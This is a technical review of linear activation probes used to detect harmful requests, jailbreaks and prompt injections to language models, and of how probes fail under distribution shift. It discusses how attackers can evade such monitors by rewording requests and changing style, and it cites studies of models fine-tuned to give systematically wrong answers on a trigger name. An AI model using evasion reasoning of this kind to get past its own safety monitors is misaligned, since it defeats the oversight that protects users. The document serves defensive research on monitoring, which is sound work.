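# Linear classifiers and probes for adversarial content detection under distribution shift

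## Linear content classifiers and how their inputs shift

Companies that run large language models screen incoming text for harmful requests, jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusal training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a web page or document the model will process). A linear probe is one screening tool that needs little computation. It takes the numbers that a language model computes while processing a text, multiplies them by fixed weights, adds the results, and flags the text if the total is high enough. Probes tend to score almost perfectly on data like their training data, but often do much worse on other data.

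In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset as the benign class and questions from BeaverTailsEval as the harmful class. The probe correctly classified 99.5% of the held-out fifth of this data, but it caught only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. It also did worse on harmless text, wrongly flagging 14% of the everyday instructions in Dolly.

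Using a larger language model did not help the probes generalize. Across seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters and two harmful training sets, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on the held-out split but detected between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench. Wang and colleagues attribute the low detection rates to the probes' reliance on wording rather than meaning.

### What a linear probe computes

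A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to what was there before:

activation after layer *l* = activation after layer *l* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and the feed-forward part transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token at one layer is that token's activation, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. Since information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt, so Wang and colleagues use the last token at the last layer. Other choices also work. For example, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos,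 2026) averages the activations of the last eight tokens at a middle or late layer.

Call the resulting vector x. The probe's score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where w is a list of d weights, one for each entry of x, and b is a single number that moves every score up or down by the same amount. Take a toy case with three entries, w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. The activation (1.5, 0.5, 7) gets 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, and with a threshold of zero the probe flags it. The third entry could be 7 or 700 and the score would be the same.

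Real weights are rarely exactly zero, but a probe can still ignore some changes in its input. The score depends only on how far the activation x lies along the weight vector w, so movement at right angles to w leaves it unchanged. Suppose a change of style, say from plain questions to bureaucratic prose, adds the same vector δ to every activation. Every score then changes by the same amount, w·δ, which is zero if δ is at right angles to w and can be large if δ has a large component along w. Real changes of style do not shift every activation equally, but this is a reasonable first approximation of what goes wrong.

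To train a probe, a developer collects prompts with labels, runs them through the language model, stores the activations and fits w and b. The language model's own weights stay as they are. The usual fitting method is logistic regression, which converts a score into an estimated probability of harm,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

and looks for the w and b that make the total penalty on the training set small. The penalty for a harmful prompt is −log p, so it is near zero when p is near one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a benign prompt it is −log(1 − p). A score of zero corresponds to p = ½, which makes zero the natural default threshold, though nothing obliges a developer to keep it. Wang and colleagues mainly use a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, and when they swapped in logistic regression on one of their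 models it broke down in much the same way.

Many choices of w usually fit the training data equally well. Tsatsos trains on at most 450 prompts, and the activations have between 3,584 and 5,120 entries. With more weights than examples, many choices of w will almost always separate the training classes perfectly, whatever the labels are. Training methods therefore add a preference, typically for small weights, that selects one of them. Two directions that classify every training prompt the same way can still disagree badly on a prompt from a different source.

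Developers put up with this because probes cost almost nothing to run. The alternative, a second language model that reads every request, can double the bill if it is about as capable as the model it guards. A probe reuses activations that the guarded model computes anyway and adds only one weighted sum. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers with comparable accuracy. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reports that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B ran in under a millisecond, while generating a reply took 50 to 500 milliseconds. That probe is a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on the same activations needs 4,097. Khatri and colleagues' accuracy figures deserve more caution than their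 timings, because they tested each probe only on data from the dataset it was trained on, and the Llama probe above scored 99.5% on the same kind of test.

### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians describe a dataset by a joint distribution p(x, y): how often each input x occurs together with each label y. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the literature using half a dozen names for overlapping ideas, and proposed to speak of dataset shift whenever this joint distribution differs between training and use. "Distribution shift" is now the commoner term for the same thing. The distribution factors in two ways,

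p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

where p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and the kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs arrive | The probability of harm given the input | Training prompts were one-line questions; users paste in whole documents |
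| Label shift (or prior probability shift) | The share of inputs that are harmful | What harmful and benign inputs look like | Half the training prompts were harmful; one user request in a thousand is |
| Concept shift | The probability of harm given the input | Which inputs arrive | The provider changes its policy on what counts as harmful |

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also lists sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups and only the proportions of the groups change. A move from mostly English to mostly Hindi traffic would be an example if the training data included some Hindi.

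The remedy depends on the kind of shift. Under label shift, the direction w can stay the same because harmful and benign inputs each look as they did before, and only the appropriate threshold changes. Concept shift requires new labels. Under covariate shift, the right answer for each input has not changed, but the probe's boundary was fitted where the training data lay and may be wrong farther away. The standard correction weights each training example by how common it is in the new data divided by how common it was in the old. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that this requires every kind of input in the new data to have had some chance of appearing in training. A style of jailbreak that nobody had thought of when the training set was built had no such chance, so reweighting old examples cannot account for it.

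Which of these categories a shift falls into depends on what x is. Suppose x is the full text of a request, and the text determines the label under a fixed policy. Then moving to a new dataset is pure covariate shift (plus perhaps some label shift), because the texts differ but each text keeps its label. A probe, however, uses only a few features of the text, as they show up along w. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the harmful training prompts contain a violent verb and 5% of the benign ones do. With equal numbers of each, a prompt with such a verb is harmful about 95% of the time. XSTest, by contrast, contains 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts deliberately written with the same alarming words in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" is a safe one). There the verb barely helps predict the label, so the relation between feature and label has changed even though the definition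 of harm is the same.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when the distribution shifts. Much of the theory of robust classification is about finding features whose relation to the label holds in every environment, where an environment is a single source of data, such as a dataset or a style of attack.

Concept shift also occurs between safety datasets. XSTest's labels record what its creators think a well-calibrated model should refuse, while OR-Bench's labels come from an automated moderation step. The two could easily label the same request differently, and a probe that learned one rule would then be marked wrong under the other even though it had not got worse. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues called shifts in which both factors change at once impossible to solve.

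No classifier can be guaranteed to work under distribution shift without some assumption about how the data will change. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips, so that everything labeled "cat" is now labeled "dog" and vice versa. From the inputs alone, no classifier could distinguish this from no change. Any guarantee that a probe will hold up under shift therefore covers only a stated set of shifts, and its value usually depends on whether real traffic stays within that set.

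### Static shifts and shifts that an attacker chooses

Most of the shifts above are static, meaning that nobody chooses them to evade the detector. Users bring new topics, write in other languages, paste in code, or hold twenty-turn conversations when the training prompts had one turn. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes did especially poorly when inputs went from short to very long. Static shifts can be severe, but a defender can measure the damage with a representative sample of the new traffic.

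Attackers can choose their inputs in response to the classifier. Someone who wants help with a crime can reword the request, see whether it gets through, and reword it again. Dive into Deep Learning gives two everyday examples of this kind of shift. Spammers learn what a filter catches and write something else. And if a lender finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more often than borrowers in sneakers, and starts lending on that basis, every applicant will soon wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy. Tone, format and vocabulary are as easy to change as shoes, so a probe that relies on them is easier to evade without changing what the request asks for.

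The difference shows up in what one has to measure. Against a static shift, the relevant number is the average share of new harmful requests that the probe flags. Against an attacker it is the share of requests for which the probe flags every rewrite that the attacker tries, which can never be higher than the share for any single one of those rewrites and is usually far lower. If a probe catches 90% of rewrites and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, an attacker with twenty tries gets at least one through 88% of the time. (Attempts are not really independent, and attackers learn from their failures, so the figure only shows how fast a good average can erode.)

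A benchmark of old jailbreaks is an awkward intermediate case. Attackers wrote the prompts, but they wrote them against other defences. When used to test a new probe, the benchmark is therefore just another fixed dataset, and a high score on it is evidence about static shift.

Good transfer between datasets does not establish adversarial robustness, because attackers who optimise directly against a probe can defeat it. Khatri and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that an outside attacker cannot easily counter a probe without access to the activations. But the attacker chooses the text that determines the activations, and so can change the activations without seeing them. Their experiments do not test the claim. Only one of their three datasets, WildJailbreak, has a labelled adversarial part, and they used only its plain requests.

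### A lost threshold and a lost ranking

Three metrics describe a probe's performance. At a given threshold, recall is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a probe with a high AUC can still fail seriously at the threshold in use.

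Suppose harmful inputs score 2 on average and benign inputs −2, both sets of scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 0. The threshold is then two standard deviations below the harmful average, so recall is 97.7%, and two above the benign average, so the false positive rate is 2.3%. AUC depends on the difference between a random harmful score and a random benign score, which averages 4 and has a standard deviation of √2 because the variances add. Tsatsos gives the general formula, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where d′ is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Here d′ is 4, so AUC is Φ(2.83), or 0.998.

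If a change of style lowers every score by 3, harmful inputs average −1 and benign ones −5. The distance between the averages is still 4 and AUC is still 0.998, but recall at threshold 0 falls to 15.9%, so the filter misses about five in six harmful requests. Monitoring AUC alone would not reveal this failure. Moving the threshold to −3 restores the original recall and false positive rate.

When attackers do the rewriting, it is more natural to assume that only the harmful inputs change, since people with innocent requests have no reason to disguise them. In that case, harmful scores again average −1, and benign scores stay at −2.

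| | Before | Every score falls by 3 | Only harmful scores fall by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at threshold 0 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| False positive rate at threshold 0 | 2.3% | under 0.0001% | 2.3% |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.760 |
| Threshold that gives 97.7% recall | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| False positive rate at that threshold | 2.3% | 2.3% | 84.1% |

Recall falls to 15.9% in both cases, so a developer can't tell them apart from missed attacks alone. If every score falls, the threshold is wrong and changing b can correct it, but if only the harmful scores fall, the probe no longer reliably ranks harmful inputs above benign ones. Restoring the old recall by changing b would then mean flagging 84% of benign traffic, so the probe needs a different w or different features.

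Label shift changes none of these three numbers, but it can still make most of a filter's flags false alarms. If the scores and the threshold of 0 stay as they were originally and one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the probe flags about 98 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,270 benign ones. About 96% of its flags are false alarms, compared with about 2% at the same threshold on a test set with equal numbers of each class.

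Real distribution shifts tend to both misplace the threshold and worsen the ranking. Tsatsos trained probes for four models on all 450 XSTest prompts and set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. At those thresholds, the probes caught 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. Part of this drop may be an artefact of setting the thresholds on training prompts, because a probe with thousands of weights gives those more extreme scores than it gives new prompts, which pushes the threshold up. At the default threshold of zero, the same probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, so a good deal of the loss came from the threshold.

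The probes also ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, where AUC was 0.67 to 0.84, than on XSTest prompts of types held out of training, where it was 0.88 to 0.93. The benign prompts in the OR-Bench comparison are hard negatives, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. At threshold zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them but at most 3% of everyday Alpaca instructions. AUC thus depends on the benign data as much as on the probe, and the same probes would have had a much higher AUC if Alpaca had been the only benign data.

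The Llama probe from the start of this section can be roughly sorted in the same way. Wang and colleagues' table gives accuracies rather than AUCs, but HarmBench contains only harmful requests and Dolly only benign ones, so the figures amount to a recall of 29% at a false positive rate of 14%. If the scores for harmful and benign requests follow normal distributions of equal variance, those rates imply an AUC of about 0.65, and the AdvBench figure implies about 0.73. Lowering the threshold would catch more of HarmBench but also flag many more of the everyday instructions in Dolly.

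## Choosing the direction: difference in means, logistic regression and worst-case guarantees

A developer whose probe ranks new inputs badly can try a different direction w. Most probes use one of three rules to choose w: difference in means, the covariance-corrected direction, or logistic regression. The training data rarely determine which rule to use. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, applied all three to Llama-3.1-8B and got clearly different directions that each separated the classes cleanly.

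### Three rules and what they use

Write μ₁ for the average harmful activation in the training set and μ₀ for the average benign one. Difference in means sets w equal to

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

so the weight on each feature is the gap between the class averages on that feature. (A feature here can be a single entry of the activation or a coordinate along any other axis.) Nothing else about the data enters. A feature on which the classes differ by 3 gets a weight of 3 whether individual prompts cluster tightly around their class average or scatter all over the place. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call probes of this kind mass-mean probes.

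The covariance-corrected direction takes the scatter into account:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, estimated after subtracting from each activation the average of its class. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of these centered features i and j, so the diagonal entries are the variances. If the features vary independently, feature i gets the weight δᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is its variance, so a noisy feature counts for less. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It gives the largest d′, the distance between the classes' average scores in standard deviations. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other direction has a higher AUC.

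The correction can also put weight on features that carry no information about the class on their own. Suppose δ = (1, 0), both variances are 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The second feature has the same average in both classes, but subtracting it cancels much of the noise it shares with the first. The corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), and its AUC is 0.95, compared with 0.76 for difference in means. If the correlation disappears in new data, the corrected direction's AUC drops to 0.70, while difference in means stays at 0.76.

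Σ is hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 entries, it contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and an estimate from a few hundred prompts has no inverse. Developers therefore blend the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix, a technique called shrinkage. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares methods for detecting hallucinations. Averaged over nine conditions, the AUC was 0.834 for the raw difference in means, 0.920 for the direction corrected with the shrunken estimate, and 0.952 for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Rescaling the activations to give every direction equal variance before fitting the logistic regression lowered its AUC to 0.790. A likely reason is that rescaling magnifies the directions whose small variances are hardest to estimate.

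Logistic regression has no closed formula, but the condition that its solution satisfies is informative. If the developer minimises the average log penalty plus λ times the squared length of w, then at the minimum

w = (1 / 2λn) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ

where the sum runs over the n training prompts, yᵢ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one, and pᵢ is the probe's estimated probability of harm. Each activation counts in proportion to the probe's error on it. Prompts that the probe classifies correctly and with confidence get a weight near 0, borderline prompts get about 0.5, and prompts that it confidently misclassifies get close to 1.

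The penalty λ determines how far w lies from the direction of δ. When λ is very large, w is tiny, every pᵢ is close to the overall share of harmful prompts, and the sum is close to a multiple of δ. When λ is close to zero and the classes are separable, the direction of w approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on the few prompts nearest the boundary. With plenty of data from two normal distributions that share a covariance matrix, w approaches Σ⁻¹δ. Comparing logistic regression with difference in means is therefore partly a comparison between two penalty strengths, and the result can change with λ.

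### Two cases with opposite answers

Suppose an activation has two independent features, content and style. Content relates to harm in the same way everywhere, but style's relationship to harm reverses from the training data to the test data. For instance, harmful training prompts might be blunt and benign ones polite, while in the test data attackers write politely and ordinary users write bluntly.

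In case (a), δ = (2, 1) and the within-class variances are 1 for content and 0.1 for style. At test the mean difference is (2, −1). Difference in means uses w = (2, 1) and gets a separation of 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3, which is smaller than the 5 in training but still positive. The corrected direction is (2/1, 1/0.1) = (2, 10), and its separation is 2·2 + 10·(−1) = −6, so benign prompts score higher on average than harmful ones.

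In case (b), the training mean difference is δ = (1, 3), the variances are 0.1 and 9, and the test mean difference is (1, −3). Difference in means uses δ as its direction, and the dot product of δ with the test mean difference is 1 − 9 = −8. The corrected direction divides each component of δ by its variance, which gives (1/0.1, 3/9), or about (10, 0.33). Its dot product with the test mean difference is 10 − 1 = 9.

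| | Case (a) | Case (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in training | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Within-class variances | (1, 0.1) | (0.1, 9) |
| Mean difference at test | (2, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Difference in means: separation at test | 3 | −8 |
| Corrected direction: separation at test | −6 | 9 |
| Difference in means: AUC in training, then at test | 0.96, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.26 |
| Corrected direction: AUC in training, then at test | 0.996, 0.13 | 0.99, 0.97 |

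(The AUC figures assume normally distributed scores and variances that do not change.)

Neither rule is always better. With independent features, difference in means still works after the reversal if the classes differ more in content than in style, measured in raw units. The same condition applies to the corrected direction, except that the differences are measured in within-class standard deviations. In case (a), style varied so little within each class that it looked like an excellent predictor, and the correction multiplied its weight by ten. In case (b), style varied so much within each class that the correction reduced its weight to almost zero.

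Whether the correction helps therefore depends on how much the unstable feature varied within each class during training. A training set with one source for each class, like the one used for Wang and colleagues' probe, probably resembles case (a), because each source has its own house style. If a developer fills each class from many sources, style varies within the classes and the correction can use that variation. Training AUC cannot show whether the correction will help, because it is higher for the corrected direction in both cases. In case (a), the corrected direction has a training AUC of 0.996 but fails completely under the shift.

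### Belrose's theorems on editing activations

Difference in means has a reputation for holding up under distribution shift. In a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Nora Belrose proved that it is "worst-case optimal" for changing a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations. That is a different task from detection, so the theorem doesn't explain the reputation.

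The labels available for editing a concept this way may be noisy, or may track a neighbouring concept instead of the one the model uses. Belrose makes only the weak assumption that the best linear predictor of the model's own concept does better on these labels than a constant predictor, which gives every input the same score. With log loss and equally many examples of each label, the lowest average loss a constant predictor can reach is log 2, about 0.69. Belrose calls a linear predictor β·x + α admissible if its average loss is strictly below that of the best constant predictor. The loss function must be convex, and raising the score must never increase the loss on a positive example or reduce it on a negative one. The losses used in logistic regression and support vector machines meet these conditions.

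The first theorem is that every admissible predictor has β·δ > 0, which means its weight vector makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the difference in means. The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that β·δ ≤ 0.

1. The average score of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples equals β·δ, so the positives score no higher on average than the negatives.
2. Replace every score by the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the average loss.
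3. Replace both class averages by the overall average, which lies between them. The positives' score rises or stays put and the negatives' score falls or stays put, so again the loss cannot rise.
4. Every input now has the same score. A constant therefore does at least as well as the original predictor, which means that the predictor was not admissible.

The second theorem is the converse. If β·δ > 0, then cβ is admissible for some positive number c and some α. At the best constant, where c = 0, the slope of the loss in c is a negative multiple of β·δ, so a small positive c lowers the loss.

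The third theorem concerns editing an activation by adding a vector u of length 1, which changes the predictor's output by u·β. The editor does not know β, so Belrose looks for the u with the best worst-case result over all admissible predictors, which is δ divided by its length. The first theorem rules out a change in the wrong direction when the edit is along δ. For any other u, some β has a positive inner product with δ and a negative one with u, and the second theorem makes that β admissible. In case (a), for example, δ = (2, 1). The predictor with weights (1, −0.5) has an inner product of 1.5 with δ, so a rescaled version of it is admissible, but its inner product with (2, 10) is 2 − 5 = −3, so an edit along (2, 10) lowers the score that it should raise.

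The theorem guarantees the sign of the change along δ but gives no positive lower bound on its size. If one part of any admissible predictor is mixed with 999 parts of the best constant, convexity keeps the mixture's loss below the constant's. The mixture is therefore also admissible, but its response to the edit is a thousandth as strong. Repeating this makes the response arbitrarily small.

None of this shows that δ makes a robust classifier. In the theorem, the predictor is fixed but unknown and the editor chooses a vector to add, whereas a detector's developer chooses the predictor and the data then change. Belrose treats the two problems separately, noting at the end of the post that reading concepts out along δ had also seemed robust to distribution shift, but leaving the explanation to future work.

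The first theorem is useful in classification when applied to the new data. Let δ′ be the mean difference in a labelled sample from a new source. If w·δ′ is zero or negative, no threshold or positive rescaling will bring the probe's log loss on that source below that of a constant prediction. Neither adjustment can therefore help the corrected direction in case (a), where w·δ′ is −6. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, removing the mean difference from the activations reduced the probe's AUC to 0.499. The theorem implies a result close to this for any binary concept, because no linear predictor can beat a constant when the class averages are equal. A follow-up EleutherAI post proves that, for balanced classes, moving each class half of δ towards the other is the smallest edit that removes all linearly available information about the label.

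### Guarantees for classification

A result that does concern classifiers takes only a few lines. Let w have length 1, and suppose that the mean difference at test is δ + s, where s is any vector of length at most r. The separation between the average scores is w·δ + w·s. The worst possible s points directly against w and costs exactly r, so the worst-case separation is

w·δ − r

Since r is the same for every w, the best w is the one that maximises w·δ. This is δ/‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, and the guarantee is then ‖δ‖ − r.

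In case (a), ‖δ‖ is 2.24. Reversing the style difference moves the mean difference from (2, 1) to (2, −1), a shift of length 2, so difference in means has a guarantee of 2.24 − 2 = 0.24. In case (b), ‖δ‖ is 3.16 and the reversal is a shift of length 6. No direction has a positive guarantee against every shift up to that length, because one of those shifts cancels δ.

This argument treats a shift of a given length as equally possible in every direction, and it measures separation in raw units, whereas AUC depends on separation relative to spread. Suppose instead that the averages can move further in directions where the activations already vary a lot, so that the possible shifts satisfy sᵀΣ⁻¹s ≤ r², meaning that they are at most r within-class standard deviations. The same reasoning then gives a worst-case d′ equal to the training d′ minus r, which is highest for the direction Σ⁻¹δ. In case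 (b), the reversal is 6/3 = 2 standard deviations and the corrected direction starts with a d′ of 3.3, so it keeps at least 1.3. In case (a), the reversal is 6.3 standard deviations, which is more than the d′ of 3.7, so no separation is guaranteed.

Each rule is thus worst-case optimal for its own set of shifts, so a developer choosing between them on this basis has to know something about which shifts to expect. A worst-case guarantee is of very little use to a developer who doesn't know which shifts it covers.

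Other worst-case results allow uncertainty about the shape of the distributions. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine*, assume that the developer knows the mean and covariance matrix of each class, and they assume nothing else. The activations may form several clusters or have long tails. For each linear boundary they consider the least favourable distributions with those means and covariances, and they choose the boundary for which the resulting error is smallest. An existing theorem gives that error: if a class average lies κ standard deviations on the correct side of the threshold, at most 1/(1 + κ²) of the class can be on the wrong side. Making κ as large as possible for both classes at once means choosing w to minimise

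√(wᵀΣ₁w) + √(wᵀΣ₀w), subject to w·δ = 1

where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariance matrices of the two classes. Standard methods of convex optimisation solve this. When the two matrices are equal, the solution is the corrected direction, and κ is half of d′.

The guarantee is safe but loose. With a d′ of 4, κ is 2 and the error in each class is at most 20%, whereas normally distributed scores would give 2.3%. In benchmarks by Lanckriet and colleagues, the linear version guaranteed 84.4% accuracy on breast cancer data and reached 97.2%. On diabetes data it guaranteed 31.2%, which is worse than guessing, and reached 73.8%. Every test used a random tenth of the same dataset.

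For a content detector, the method's weak point is that it assumes the means are known. In case (a), the corrected direction guarantees at most 22% error in each class for any distribution with the training means and covariances. When style reverses, the means change, and the same probe ranks benign prompts above harmful ones 87% of the time. *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification* (Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 2002) extends the method to handle errors in estimating the means and covariances, but a small estimation error is a much milder problem than a reversal.

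Kim, Magnani and Boyd, in *Robust Fisher Discriminant Analysis*, let the means and covariances themselves vary. They assume that the true values lie somewhere in a known convex set, and that the class averages do not coincide anywhere in it. Their aim is the w whose worst-case Fisher ratio,

(w·δ)² / wᵀ(Σ₁ + Σ₀)w

is as large as possible. The solution takes two steps. Find the means and covariances in the set for which the classes are hardest to separate, then compute the ordinary corrected direction for those values. Kim and colleagues prove that this direction is optimal over the whole set.

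Suppose that only the covariances are uncertain, each by up to a fixed distance from its estimate, and let ρ be the sum of the two distances. The hardest case simply adds ρ to every variance, and the solution is

w = (Σ₁ + Σ₀ + ρI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. This is shrinkage again, now with a worst-case argument behind it. With ρ = 0 it gives the corrected direction, and as ρ grows it turns towards δ, so difference in means is what remains for a developer who puts no trust in the estimated covariance. In case (a), the separation at test becomes positive once ρ exceeds 0.4. In case (b) it stays positive until ρ passes 2.0. Any value in between survives both reversals, which neither pure rule manages. That is a property of these invented numbers and real data may offer no such window, but it is a reason to try intermediate amounts of shrinkage and not only the two extremes.

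The method helps more if the developer can say which feature is unreliable. Suppose the style difference in case (a) could be anything from −1 to 1. The classes are hardest to separate when it is 0, so the robust direction gives style no weight. Its AUC is 0.92 both in training and after the reversal, whereas difference in means falls from 0.96 to 0.85. In case (b), the same method gives 0.99 before and after. The robust direction performs slightly worse on the training distribution but is fully protected against this one kind of shift, provided that someone has correctly identified style as the feature that shifts.

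Kim and colleagues had no such knowledge in their experiments. They estimated the uncertain set by resampling the training data, on two benchmarks with 208 and 351 examples. Their robust version did substantially better than ordinary discriminant analysis when the training set was small, but the advantage disappeared as the training set grew. Resampling measures how much an estimate would vary with another draw from the same source, and it can't show what a new source or attack style would look like. A set built this way therefore protects against having too little data but offers no particular protection against shift. The result is still relevant to probes because they usually have too little data relative to the size of Σ.

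### Comparisons under real shifts

The early experimental evidence on rules for fitting probes comes from Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 models that answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and make systematic mistakes when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The probes are meant to recover the correct answer from the activations, whatever the model outputs.

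In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. The wording changes very little, but the usual link between the correct answer and the model's output no longer holds. They report how much of the gap between two reference AUCs each probe recovers. The lower AUC comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers (0.53 on average for hard questions), and the upper from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts (0.87).

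| Rule | Gap recovered, Alice to Bob | Gap recovered, easy Alice to hard Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Covariance-corrected | 73% | 60% |

On the harder test, the figures correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.76 for both logistic regression and difference in means, and 0.73 for the corrected direction. Difference in means did better on all five arithmetic datasets, by 13 points on addition and 17 on subtraction. But logistic regression did better on the text datasets where the gap is wide enough to measure reliably, including by 18 points on deciding whether one sentence implies another. An earlier version of the paper had only an addition dataset and concluded that difference in means generalised best. Belrose cites the paper in his remark about robust read-out, but the advantage of difference in means almost disappeared once Mallen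 and colleagues added more tasks.

The text datasets are the closer match for a content detector, but these experiments label truth rather than adversarial content, and the researchers trained the shift into the model. The shift is also milder than a jailbreak, since nobody was rewording the questions to fool the probe.

Neither logistic regression nor difference in means wins consistently in newer comparisons. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained deception detectors on different types of lie and found difference in means generally the weakest of the alternatives to logistic regression that it tried. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook prose and tested them on other facts in other styles. Difference in means did better than logistic regression on clinical notes, whose shorthand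 was furthest from the training style. A stronger penalty on large weights turns logistic regression towards difference in means, so the paper's suggestion that this penalty ties logistic regression too closely to the textbook examples is doubtful. If the penalty contributed to the gap, it was more likely too weak.

The corrected direction came last of the three rules in both of Mallen and colleagues' tests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* reported that it improved results on familiar data but generalised worse than difference in means. Case (a) would explain this if style varied little within each class of the training sets, as it tends to in sets built from templates. None of these sources measured the variances, so this explanation is a guess.

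The most direct evidence for malicious prompts is in Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which repeatedly trained classifiers on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. On the same Llama-3.1-8B activations, logistic regression averaged 81.8% accuracy, while a method that assigns each prompt to the nearer class mean, with distances corrected for covariance, averaged 76.0%. (If the classes share one covariance matrix, this method amounts to using the direction Σ⁻¹δ.) The gap was widest on prompt injections hidden in other text, at 31 points on the BIPIA dataset and 37 on llmail. But 95.3% of BIPIA is malicious, so accuracy there is almost the same as recall, and a badly placed threshold could account for much of the difference. Fomin's comparison does not include plain difference in means.

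An average over many datasets can also hide changes in ranking between them. *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran the same kind of test on 29 datasets with several probe designs and found that the ranking on individual datasets often differed from the overall one. For example, the simple linear probe had the best recall on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections. Results also vary less between fitting rules than between test sets. The two methods in Fomin's comparison differed by six points, while accuracy on held-out datasets of plainly harmful requests ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 90.8% on AdvBench.

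## Choosing features that stay predictive: invariance and causal features

Kim and colleagues' robust direction can still work when the relationship between style and the label reverses, but only if someone has already identified style as the unreliable feature. A developer with training data from several sources can sometimes identify unreliable features by checking whether each feature predicts the label equally well in all of them.

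Suppose a classifier uses two yes-or-no features of a request, one for its meaning and one for its style. The meaning feature matches the label for 75% of requests in every source. The style feature matches the label for 90% of requests in one training source and 80% in another. It matches for only 10% in new data, where attackers have copied the polite phrasing of ordinary users and ordinary users have become terse. Half the requests in each source are harmful, and within each class the two features err independently.

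If the training sources are the same size, style agrees with the label 85% of the time overall. The best classifier on the pooled data weights each feature by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is right to how often it is wrong. The weights are ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for style and ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for meaning. Because style has the larger weight, the classifier always gives the answer that style alone would give.

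| Accuracy | Training source 1 | Training source 2 | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Meaning alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If only the attackers change their style, the classifier still passes 85% of benign requests, but it catches just 10% of the harmful ones.

On a held-out split of the training data, the classifier with both features would score ten points higher. It may be the right choice for some traffic, because its average accuracy is higher as long as fewer than about 13% of future requests come from the new distribution. But attackers can raise that share by sending as many requests in the new style as they like.

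A developer could see from the training data that style may not stay predictive, because it is less reliable in one source than in the other. With 100 prompts from each source, the gap between 90% and 80% is about two standard errors, and with 200 a developer would usually detect it. A set of features is invariant if the probability of harm given those features is the same in every environment considered, which is true here of meaning but not of style.

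### Why an invariant set is worst-case optimal

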